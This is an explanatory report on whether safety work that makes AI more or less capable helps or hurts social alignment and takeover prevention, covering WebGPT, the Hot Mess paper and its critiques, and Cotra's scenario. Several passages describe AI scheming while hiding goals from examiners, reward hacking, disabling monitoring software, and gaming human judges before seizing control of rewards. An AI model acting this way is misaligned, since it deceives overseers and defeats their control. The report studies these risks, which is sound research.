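# Making AI More or Less Capable for Safety: Conflicts Between Social Alignment and Takeover Prevention

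## Two aims called alignment, and two ways of changing what a model can do

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It can involve making a system more capable, for example by changing a model so that it states fewer falsehoods, or deliberately making it less capable, for example by keeping dangerous biology out of the text a model learns from. Many researchers mainly want the AI systems that companies deploy to serve society well, while others mainly want to prevent any AI system from taking lasting power over humans. Both aims are called "alignment", but a change that helps with one can look like a setback for the other.

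An early, well-documented dispute of this sort concerned WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI presented in December 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, tended to hallucinate (present false statements as fact) when a question called for obscure knowledge. WebGPT looked things up before answering. It could search the web, follow links, scroll through pages and copy out passages, and it had to cite its sources so that people could check them. It made false statements less often than GPT-3 did.

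Paul Christiano, who had earlier led a team on alignment at OpenAI, encouraged the WebGPT project and thought the argument that it was risky was very weak. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, strongly disagreed. In the comments under Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), he called WebGPT "one of the most in-expectation harmful projects that OpenAI has worked on". He described it as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and saw no obvious use for it in safety. OpenAI had judged the model nowhere near capable enough to do damage through its browser, but acknowledged that the risk would grow with capability.

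Both men worry about AI takeover, so their disagreement was not about whether to care about society or catastrophe. Jacob Hilton, who led the project, defended it on both grounds. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022) presents truthful language models mainly as practice for aligning far more capable systems later. Direct benefits to society were a secondary reason, which Hilton considered somewhat speculative.

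Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next tokens would have been slightly more probable. The network acquires facts, languages and skills as a by-product of getting better at prediction. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a much smaller amount of chosen material to bring out the behaviour they want.

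OpenAI first fine-tuned WebGPT to copy people who answered questions using the browser. It then trained a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used that model's scores to improve WebGPT's answers. It did this either through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, or through rejection sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The training mostly taught the model to look up facts, and probably didn't store many new ones in the model itself.

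### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Suppose a company uses an AI system to assign staff to tasks. The system finds the most productive assignment when age and gender play no part, but when they do, it favors one group and the assignments get worse. Since the system is able to plan well, the problem is its propensity to favor that group.

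Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the distinction a mathematical form. For capabilities they took over a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of succeeding at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. More ability always helps. With propensities this fails, because one can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. So each task gets a band, with a lower limit and an upper limit, and the formula gets a second factor:

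P = A × σ(a(θ − lower)) × σ(a(upper − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. The curve is also steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to one half at the limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor goes to 1 and the formula reduces to the capability formula, so on this account a capability is the special case in which a higher θ never lowers the probability.

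One of their examples offers a choice of a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Both miss the best choice, the 50% chance of $30, although either could easily do the arithmetic.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on six families of language models, using prompts to push each model's tendencies one way or the other. Tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capabilities and tendencies together predicted it better than either did alone. Prompts don't change a model's weights, so at least some tendencies can shift a long way without changing what the model has learned.

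A test score alone does not show which of the two explains it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from successfully showing it in performance. A model that fails a chemistry test may lack the capability, or may have it and not use it. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants help with chemistry homework, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model could do if its tendencies changed.

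### Three ideals under one word

"Aligned" describes a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to be clear about what is supposed to match what. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, found three sets of answers in the machine learning literature, which they treat as three separate ideals. They call two of these "social judiciousness" and "takeover avoidance". This report uses the plainer terms social alignment and takeover prevention.

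| Ideal | What has to match | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | AI behaviour that developers can measure locally | The developers' intentions |
| Social alignment | Deployed AI systems in realistic settings | Some external normative standard |
| Takeover prevention | Whatever very advanced AI systems optimize for | Targets that involve no takeover |

Task reliability is the most ordinary of the three. In this sense, an AI system is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Following instructions better and hallucinating less both count as improvements in alignment. Oddly, so does practically any improvement in a useful skill.

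Assessing social alignment requires looking at how a model is used as well as at the model itself. Jha and colleagues call a system socially misaligned if its outputs, in the contexts where people deploy it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommender system may increase clicks as its designers intended while its users become addicted or polarised, so a system can be reliable at its task and still be socially misaligned. This misalignment can come from biased or unrepresentative training data, or from powerful people using a system that works well for bad ends.

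Takeover prevention is about what a system steers toward. Under the paper's definition, a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. A system may end up with a different target from the one its designers intended, and with enough foresight it would then have a reason to hide that target until humans could no longer interfere. This worry concerns systems more capable than any that researchers can yet examine, so they study stand-ins, such as the apparent goals or preferences of current models. The definition also covers systems that don't threaten anybody's control, such as a program that optimizes for petty fraud. From here on, takeover prevention refers to the narrower aim of ensuring that no AI system gains lasting power over humans against their will.

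This three-way split grew out of an earlier and messier list. Grietzer and Jha (2024), in *The Problem With the Word "Alignment"*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group, counted six problems that at least some people call *the* alignment problem:

- avoiding takeover by AI agents that come to optimize for something of their own;
- making the information processing of AI systems intelligible to humans;
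- making AI systems good at solving problems as a user or designer specifies them;
- making sure that AI systems enhance human agency and do not erode it;
- getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function, meaning a full account of what humans value and how much;
- making sure that AI systems lead to good outcomes for society in the long run.

The 2026 paper keeps takeover and problem-solving almost unchanged, as takeover prevention and task reliability. Human agency and long-run outcomes fit roughly under social alignment. The paper has no separate ideal for intelligibility or value learning, perhaps because they seem more like ways to reach a good result than results themselves.

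Grietzer and Jha focus on what happens when someone treats one of the six problems as if it were all of them, without saying so. Their main example is a view they name after Berkeley, where a research group developed it in the late 2010s. It holds that teaching AI systems human values is effectively necessary for preventing takeover and effectively sufficient for a good future. They doubt both claims. Friends can be respectful and helpful to each other without a complete account of what the other wants, so full knowledge of human values may not be necessary. Nor is it sufficient, because a system could understand those values very well and not care about them.

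The same essay describes a dispute over task reliability similar to the one over WebGPT. Many mainstream AI researchers count progress on reliability as alignment work, while researchers at the core of the AI risk community dismiss it as capabilities research presented as safety work. Grietzer and Jha want each side to explain how it thinks progress on reliability affects the chance of takeover, because that is what the two sides disagree about and the word "alignment" hides it.

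Could one prevent takeover and leave the social problems unsolved? A reader put nearly this question in the comments, asking how avoiding takeover differs from protecting human agency. The reply gave two ways to pursue the one without much thought for the other. A person might campaign for a halt to AI development. Or a person might aim for benevolent paternalism, in which AI systems keep humans happy and humans have no autonomy left. (Whether that second arrangement would itself amount to a takeover depends on whether the humans agreed to it.)

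*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), an earlier economics paper, distinguishes two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. *Direct alignment* means that a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, even if this harms other people. *Social alignment* means that it pursues goals consistent with the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's invented examples, Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the data because he wants no racial bias. The program picks up race anyway from names, addresses and schools, so direct alignment fails. In the other, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is polarising people politically, and carries on. The recommender is directly aligned, since it does what Mark wants, but it is not socially aligned because it harms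 everyone else.

The two notions of social alignment overlap but differ. Korinek and Balwit take their standard from welfare economics. Ideally it would weigh the welfare of everyone concerned, but nobody can compute that, so they settle for a partial ranking of outcomes that society can agree on. Jha and colleagues define only failure, as contributing to harmful trends, so a system that changed nothing would pass. Korinek and Balwit count Ted's program as a failure of direct alignment, whereas by Jha and colleagues' 2026 definitions it both fails at its task and harms society. Korinek and Balwit also have no separate category for takeover, in which a system would both defy its operator and damage society. The 2026 division is more useful for deciding whether safety work should make models more or less capable, because it keeps takeover separate.

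These ideals don't divide researchers into two opposing groups. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the popular picture of an "Ethics" camp, which attends to present harms such as discrimination, and an "Alignment" camp, which attends to human extinction. It argues that these stereotypes overlap, that people within each camp disagree with one another, and that many researchers fit neither. Many people on both sides support the same regulations. One difference the paper does find is over likelihood. People near the Alignment stereotype expect that AI agents beyond human control will eventually be possible, while people near the Ethics stereotype think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This is a disagreement about facts, and a person could hold either view and still want both aims met.

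### Changing ability for the sake of safety

A change that developers make to a system for safety reasons is a *capability-enhancing intervention* if it makes the system better at some task, and a *capability-limiting intervention* if it makes the system worse at some task or leaves it without some knowledge. WebGPT looks like a clear example of enhancement, since OpenAI wanted a model that produced fewer falsehoods and the result was one that could do research on the web.

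The words "for safety reasons" can be hard to apply. Habryka at first took the people behind WebGPT to be working mainly on capabilities, which would put the project outside the definition. After other commenters objected, he granted that guessing at motives is iffy and that he was surprised how many safety-minded people had driven the work. The weights would be the same whatever the motives, so the definition identifies a kind of decision, and one has to examine the model to find out what a change does to it.

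Data filtering, in which developers remove selected text before pretraining, is a clear case of limitation. A model trained without text on a subject will not learn that subject unless it can infer it from related material, and nobody can elicit knowledge the model never learned. Jha and colleagues say filtering could serve both social alignment and takeover prevention, with little loss of the abilities users want.

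Refusal training can make a model seem to have lost an ability that it largely still has. Developers fine-tune the model on examples in which it declines certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. It may then fail a naive test of that ability, but most of what it learned in pretraining remains in the weights, and someone who rewords the request cleverly or fine-tunes the model a little more may well recover it. If capability means what a system can do when it tries, or when someone draws the ability out of it, then refusal training changes the model's propensity without limiting its capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize existing tests of propensity for often conflating tendencies, abilities and refusals, the same confusion that makes a model that refuses look like one that lacks the knowledge. This matters for takeover prevention because refusals restrict users'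 access to the model's knowledge, but a system pursuing an aim of its own could still use it.

Training a model to say "I don't know" is harder to classify. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses at the other 40, getting 5 right by luck. It gives 65 correct answers and 35 false ones. If fine-tuning teaches it to admit ignorance exactly when it doesn't know the answer, it gives 60 correct answers, no false ones, and 40 admissions of ignorance. It knows as much as before, and whether it has improved depends on the measure. It no longer gives false answers, but it also gives five fewer correct ones. TruthfulQA, which OpenAI used to test WebGPT, is a set of questions built around common misconceptions. It scores truthfulness and informativeness separately for this reason, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not as informative.

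Psychologists call the tendency at work *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of pronouncing on things one does not know. It is one of four propensities that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured, with prudent silence at the opposite end of the scale. They report that combining this measure with measures of a model's capabilities improved predictions on benchmarks where half the questions cannot be answered from the supplied passage, which is about where one would expect the tendency to matter. Still, the training may change more than a tendency. To admit ignorance at the right moments, a model needs some way to distinguish what it knows from what it does not, and if it could not do this before training, it has gained a skill.

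Hilton's account of truthful models divides falsehoods in much the same way. He calls a statement a *negligent* falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and the system could feasibly have known this, and he counts such statements as failures of alignment. Other falsehoods come from a lack of ability. Human feedback can teach a model to stop making negligent falsehoods, while a browser mostly helps with what the model could not have known. WebGPT had both, and Hilton accepted some work on capabilities as long as it did not become the main focus. The label "capability-enhancing" therefore fits WebGPT's browser much better than its training on human feedback.

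Capability restraint, by contrast, means slowing or stopping the development of more capable systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. Such a pause would not have changed what GPT-4 itself could do. Conversely, developers can filter a subject out of one model while the field as a whole keeps building more capable ones.

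Much of the argument over WebGPT is about whether it sped up AI development. Habryka expected the project to draw more researchers into training language models by reinforcement learning in a browser, to raise the economic returns from AI, and so to bring dangerous systems sooner, though he did not think GPT-3 was capable enough for internet access to make it dangerous. Christiano answered that almost all of the acceleration comes from scaling up to more powerful models, or from products that bring in money, hype and further investment. Another commenter in Hilton's thread pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a paper on language models with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT appeared, which is some evidence that OpenAI was following the field in this area and did not speed it up much.

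## Harms from competence and harms from incompetence

Jha and colleagues divide threat models, or accounts of where a bad outcome would come from, into two kinds. *Harms from incompetence* come from AI systems that are incompetent at some set of tasks. *Harms from misdirected competence*, or competence harms for short, come from systems that are highly competent at some set of tasks.

The phrase "some set of tasks" is loose. Practically every system is good at some tasks and bad at others, so almost any harm could count as either kind. For example, a résumé screener that rejects good applicants is bad at judging people but very good at processing thousands of résumés quickly. Under a stricter test, a harm comes from incompetence if making the system better at the task its deployers set would reduce the harm, and from competence if it would increase the harm. "Better" has to mean more capable,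 with the system's tendencies unchanged. Otherwise any bad behaviour would count as a failure to do the task properly, and every harm would be classed as incompetence.

### Applying the test

Jha and colleagues give predictive policing as an example of an incompetence harm. Police forces use predictive policing software to decide where to send patrols, based on records of past crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a simple case with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. The model works like an urn of coloured balls, red for A and black for B. Each day the software draws a ball at random, and its colour decides where the officer goes. The software then puts the ball back and, if the officer found a crime, adds another of the same colour.

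Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of visits to neighbourhood A and 11% of visits to neighbourhood B. Ensign and colleagues want each area to get police in proportion to its crime, which would mean about 48% of visits for A and 52% for B. In the long run, though, the model sends the officer to B practically every day. The recorded crime totals for A and B grow like savings accounts that pay 10% and 11% interest. The gap is small at first, but eventually the second account holds almost all the money. Officers find no crime in a neighbourhood they have stopped visiting, so the mistake never shows up in the data.

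Even when two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the model's long-run split of patrols between them depends on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so one neighbourhood could end up with 95% of the patrols and the other with 5%.

Including crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not remove it. Ensign and colleagues found that adjusting the data fed into the software, without changing the software itself, lets the model learn the true crime rates and stops the runaway patrols. This is a harm from incompetence because a better system reduces it.

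Real police data are worse than the data in the model, which assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that accurate records of when and where crimes occur do not exist and never will, because not all victims report crimes and police find more crime where they look harder. The paper therefore calls predictive policing a practically impossible task. If this is right, a better system would do less harm but nobody can build one, so the sensible remedy is to stop using the software.

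If a recommender system built to maximise clicks gets them by showing people posts that outrage them, a more capable version will do this more effectively and cause more harm. Whether the harm comes from competence or incompetence depends on what the deployers asked for. If they had asked for posts that people would later be glad to have read, showing the same outrage-provoking posts would be a sign of incompetence.

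Critics may also overestimate what such systems can do. Raji and colleagues use Lee Vinsel's term *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts a company's marketing claims as true. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for targeting voters by personality, whose personality scores were barely better than chance. A recommender that can hardly influence anyone does little harm from competence, even if its owners tell advertisers that it is persuasive.

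A coding agent might wipe a database because it confused two folders, and a more capable agent would make that mistake less often. But *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, argues that many blunders that look like incompetence come from a wrongly learned goal. Training rewards a coding agent when its code passes tests, so the agent may learn to make tests pass, which is not quite what the user wants.

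The essay illustrates the difference with two military drones that each shoot a child. One drone cannot aim. The other learned from training data in which only the soldiers wore hats, so it shoots people in hats, and the child was wearing one. Better aim would make the first drone safer and the second deadlier, although the two incident reports might read the same. In the case of the deleted database, it would help to know whether the agent was capable of leaving the data alone. Rerunning the task with an explicit warning would be a first step toward finding out.

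Takeover is a harm from competence. Jha and colleagues say that concerns about takeover are necessarily concerns about competence, whereas social alignment has to deal with harms from both competence and incompetence. Suppose a company tells an AI system to run its logistics, and the system ends up in control of the company. The system has failed its owners, but more skill at planning, negotiating and operating computers would have made it better at both running logistics and getting control.

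### Facial recognition

Facial recognition causes harms of both kinds. Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match, one of many failures that Raji and colleagues describe. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition product, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. The software falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of whom were people of colour.

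Some of these errors come from the model and some from the people who sell or use it. Amazon replied that police should set the software to report only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. But its own blog posts and sales campaigns had used 80% or 85%, as the ACLU did, and it had buried the advice to raise the setting in manuals that users did not read. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of one year's searches, and other departments uploaded sketches or pictures of celebrities. More diverse training data would make the model more accurate on darker-skinned faces, but it would not fix a badly chosen setting or a bad photo.

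As an invented example, suppose a company improves the model that police use to scan a crowd of 10,000 darker-skinned people, ten of whom are on a watch list. The old model wrongly flags 1% of the people who are not on the list and catches six of the ten who are, producing about 106 alerts, of which about 6% are correct. The new model wrongly flags 0.1% and catches nine, producing about 19 alerts, of which nearly half are correct.

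About 90 fewer innocent people get stopped, so this incompetence harm has shrunk. The police have also caught three more people on the list, which would please most people if the list contained murder suspects. But if the crowd is a protest and the list contains its organisers, the harm from surveillance has grown. The police have caught more organisers, and they have more reason to scan the next crowd because an alert is now worth acting on. This is a competence harm because it grew with the accuracy of the software.

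The conflict in this example can also arise within social alignment, even if nobody is concerned about AI takeover. Two people who both want to protect darker-skinned people from unjust policing could disagree about whether the company should improve its training data at all. Jha and colleagues mention IBM, whose software was among the face classifiers that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 to be racially biased. IBM had also tested facial recognition with the New York police. Jha and colleagues do not say what IBM should have done, but they ask researchers to specify whether biased data or misuse by the powerful worries them, since the remedies differ.

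Bad software doesn't reliably protect people from surveillance, because institutions may use it anyway. New York's transit authority ran a pilot of facial recognition with a reported error rate of 100%, and still went ahead with the programme. If institutions will use software that doesn't work, keeping it inaccurate is a poor substitute for rules about who may scan whom. Better accuracy is also compatible, at least in principle, with strict limits on use.

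### Systems that do not work

Raji and colleagues think that much of the debate about AI concerns whether a system is fair, explainable or open to abuse, and takes for granted that it does what its makers say. Their paper begins, "Deployed AI systems often do not work". They consider this a simpler problem than the harms of working systems, because those harms have to be weighed against benefits, whereas a product that doesn't work should not be on the market.

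They started from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile. They kept the 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology claimed to be AI or data-driven and the reported harm came from its failure. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face;
- engineering failures, in the design of a system, its execution or its safety features;
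- failures after deployment, when conditions change, someone attacks the system or people use it in unplanned ways;
- failures of communication, when sellers exaggerate what a product can do or sell it for the wrong purpose.

Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later. Idaho built a formula to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its builders had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of data entry errors and nonsensical data, and they built the formula from the rest.

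After the BBC exposed cheating on English tests for international students in Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of the 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won.

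All of these are incompetence harms, and existing law can address some of them. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving intent to deceive. Deception law would be little help against harms from a face scanner that works as advertised.

The 283 cases show that AI systems fail in many ways, and that these failures can ruin people's lives even when the technology is unsophisticated. The cases can't be used to estimate what share of deployed systems fail, because Raji and colleagues picked out failures from a collection of things that had already gone wrong.

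Raji and colleagues also called fears of losing control of a very intelligent system extremely premature, since an AI system has to work before it can work too well. They wrote this in 2022, before ChatGPT, and it no longer describes general-purpose models well, since these now answer graduate-level science questions and repair real software. But the ordinary failures persist. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the same taxonomy in discussing general-purpose AI, and warned that some faults may appear only in real use and that even an informative test would miss them.

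### Consistent failures and erratic failures

Capable models still fail, and the way they fail may be a clue to what more capable ones will do. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether such models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically, like a person whose life is a mess. Their method borrows a standard piece of statistics:

error = bias² + variance

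Put the same question to a model many times. Bias measures how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias. The textbook version of the method trains a model over and over again and compares the results, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and sampled its answers repeatedly. They then defined

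error-incoherence = variance / error,

which runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is scatter. For a set of questions, they added up the variance over all of them and divided by the total error.

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40, and its error-incoherence is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. Its successor has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.12, which halves total error to 0.20 but raises error-incoherence to 60%. Erratic errors make up most of the successor's remaining error, even though it is much more accurate than the first model and only slightly more erratic.

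Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba that comes in several sizes. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, in which a model fixes reported problems in real software and automatic tests check the result;
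- questions about a model's own attitudes, for instance to being shut down or having its goals changed.

They took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they sampled three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

The clearest pattern Hägele and colleagues found was that, on every task, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget usually reduced this share, but the effect was much smaller. Averaging several answers cut the variance as theory predicts, but an agent cannot average its actions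 if it can't undo them.

How incoherence changed with model size depended on the difficulty of the question and the model family. Hägele and colleagues estimated difficulty by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about each question. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more incoherent, although this trend was noisy. Incoherence also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3 family.

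In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow it reliably.

### From scattered errors to takeover risk

In a revised blog post about their paper, Hägele and colleagues describe their results as a piece of evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AI systems coherently pursuing goals they weren't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If most failures turn out to be like this, harms from incompetence deserve more concern, and takeover perhaps less.

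One old fear about advanced AI is that a system will become very good at achieving goals before its training has settled which goals it should have. Such a system would fail consistently, because it would be able to get what it was after. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against the fear. This argument is reasonable, but a commenter who made it under RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critical post on LessWrong, called the evidence extremely weak.

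RobertM's main objection is that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has almost perfectly incoherent errors, but he saw no reason to conclude that it would not pursue goals contrary to his interests. In the comments, a member of the paper's team replied that this would be a much better position, since any goal the model was not trained to pursue would probably change from one run to the next. That is somewhat reassuring if takeover requires many copies of a system to cooperate over months, but less so if one run can do lasting damage.

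The measure also ignores how much each error matters. Suppose a model fails 1,000 times at tasks of equal weight. In 990 cases it blunders at random, and in the other ten it consistently tries to switch off the software that monitors it. Its error-incoherence would be about 99%, but the ten consistent failures would matter to anyone trying to prevent takeover.

Bias is also a poor measure of whether a system has the wrong goal. RobertM pointed out that the small networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, and nobody would call them misaligned. The policing model is another example. When B has slightly more crime than A, the model ends up sending the officer to B every time, so its error is all bias. When the two areas have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run split varies at random around the correct one, so the error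 is all variance. In both cases the software has no goal of its own, and the harm comes from incompetence.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can only measure bias where they know the correct answer, which limits what they can say about hidden or open-ended goals. This limit matters a great deal for *scheming*, in which a system pursues an unintended goal while hiding it from the people in charge. RobertM complained that the paper basically assumes there are no schemers. The team member replied that a schemer fits the framework well, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which the framework counts as bias. This is true once the schemer acts, but while it is still hiding, it gives the answers its examiners want, so its plans add nothing to the measured bias.

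Part of a model's bias may come from a training objective that differs from what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had little of this bias, but they worry that where the objective is wrong, such bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink. They therefore want relatively more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success. Takeover by a system that competently pursues a badly specified goal is still possible on their account.

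The finding about size has since run into a more technical problem. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question:

| How the nine answers fall | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1 |
| One correct, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |
| Four correct, three on one wrong option, two on the other | 0.997 |
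| Three on each option | 0.94 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores as maximally incoherent, and one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores as quite coherent. This happens because, with answers in this form, the formula treats the most common answer almost as if it were the model's average answer. If that answer is correct, bias is zero and every mistake counts as variance. Hägele and colleagues also used a formula based on the Brier score, a measure of squared error, but the first two rows would still score about 0.89 and 0.11.

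Over a whole test, the measure is roughly the number of times a model departs from its most common answer, divided by the number of times it is wrong. Questions that a weak model always gets wrong in the same way lower its score. A stronger model gets those questions right, so its score can be higher even if it changes its answers less often.

Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 using four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. The same was true on GPQA. This seriously weakens the suggestion that larger language models become more erratic on hard questions.

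The observation about reasoning length is better supported, but people disagree about what explains it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one. That would be a property of the questions, and it could produce the pattern even among answers to the same question. Scatter also doesn't necessarily indicate confusion, since the best strategy in many games is to randomise, as a commenter under RobertM's post noted.

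Graham and colleagues add that a coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions meant to rule out both explanations and asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each question 20 times. On average, the models took the equivalent of only 1.06 different positions per question. The questions were short and the models had no tools, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that errors scatter on long tasks.

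The paper's team accepted part of the criticism. One member agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The member who answered RobertM in detail apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post and revised it. The new version describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. This member still stood by the paper, arguing that the link with task length is extremely robust and that measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do.

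Erratic failures can themselves be dangerous. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a third LessWrong post, distinguishes an agent that loses track of an important instruction during a long task, an agent that never checks for a danger it could have found, and an agent that has all the facts but acts badly because its values are flawed. Repeating the instruction just before the harmful step could test for the first failure, and giving the agent an easy way to ask for more information could test for the second. If the agent still does the harmful thing after both, its values are the likely cause.

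The post predicts that lost instructions explain most of the variation in long tasks, though nobody has yet tested this on the paper's data. Its author worries more about unreliable agents gradually weakening society than about scheming. He or she wants research to make agents more coherent, but grants that people may one day regret making them coherent enough to scheme.

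## The argument that the two agendas conflict

Wanting agents that are coherent enough to be reliable but not coherent enough to scheme is one example of a wider problem. Jha and colleagues argue that a realistic intervention can advance one kind of alignment and set back another. Their main example is reducing hallucination. A model that states fewer falsehoods spreads less misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it has become more competent, and perhaps better at scheming.

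Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An intervention makes an AI system more competent at something, and this reduces a social harm.
2. The same competence would help a misaligned system pursue its goals or hide them.
3. Nothing that comes with the intervention offsets this danger.
4. No other intervention gives the same social benefit without the added competence.

If the first three are true, the intervention helps social alignment and harms takeover prevention. The fourth makes the conflict hard to avoid. By comparison, a painkiller that damages the liver doesn't force a choice between pain relief and a healthy liver if another painkiller works just as well without the damage.

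Jha and colleagues do not state the fourth premise. They say that if any intervention helps one ideal and harms another, no single ideal can unify the two, and they compare such ideals to "red all over" and "green all over". That comparison is too strong. Nothing can be both red all over and green all over, but we can easily conceive of a world where AI serves society well and never takes over. The premises could instead show that some ways of pursuing one aim set back the other, and that in some cases there is no better way.

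### Specific countermeasures

The third premise draws on a scenario in Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). An imaginary company, Magma, trains a very capable model, Alex, to do scientific research. Magma first trains Alex to predict and imitate, then uses reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with rewards that depend heavily on human judgement. Magma races to build the most powerful model it can. It works hard to make Alex behave well in everyday situations but takes only the most obvious precautions against takeover. Cotra argued that under these assumptions a takeover is more likely than not.

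Magma's safety work resembles ordinary product safety. If Alex answers some questions deceptively, the researchers add more questions of that kind to its training, penalise the deceptive answers, and test Alex on similar questions it hasn't seen. Cotra expected such methods to fix the great majority of everyday problems, including prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm and agents that delete codebases.

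They would not fix the underlying problem, which is that Alex's reward depends on how its behaviour looks to the people judging it. When the judges are mistaken, Alex gets more reward by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. If Magma hires more thoughtful judges, Alex gets more reward by learning what they still miss. Cotra called this strategy "playing the training game". In the laboratory it does limited damage, much like employees flattering a boss. Later, when many copies of Alex run research that humans can no longer follow, the best way to get a high reward may be to seize control of the rewards.

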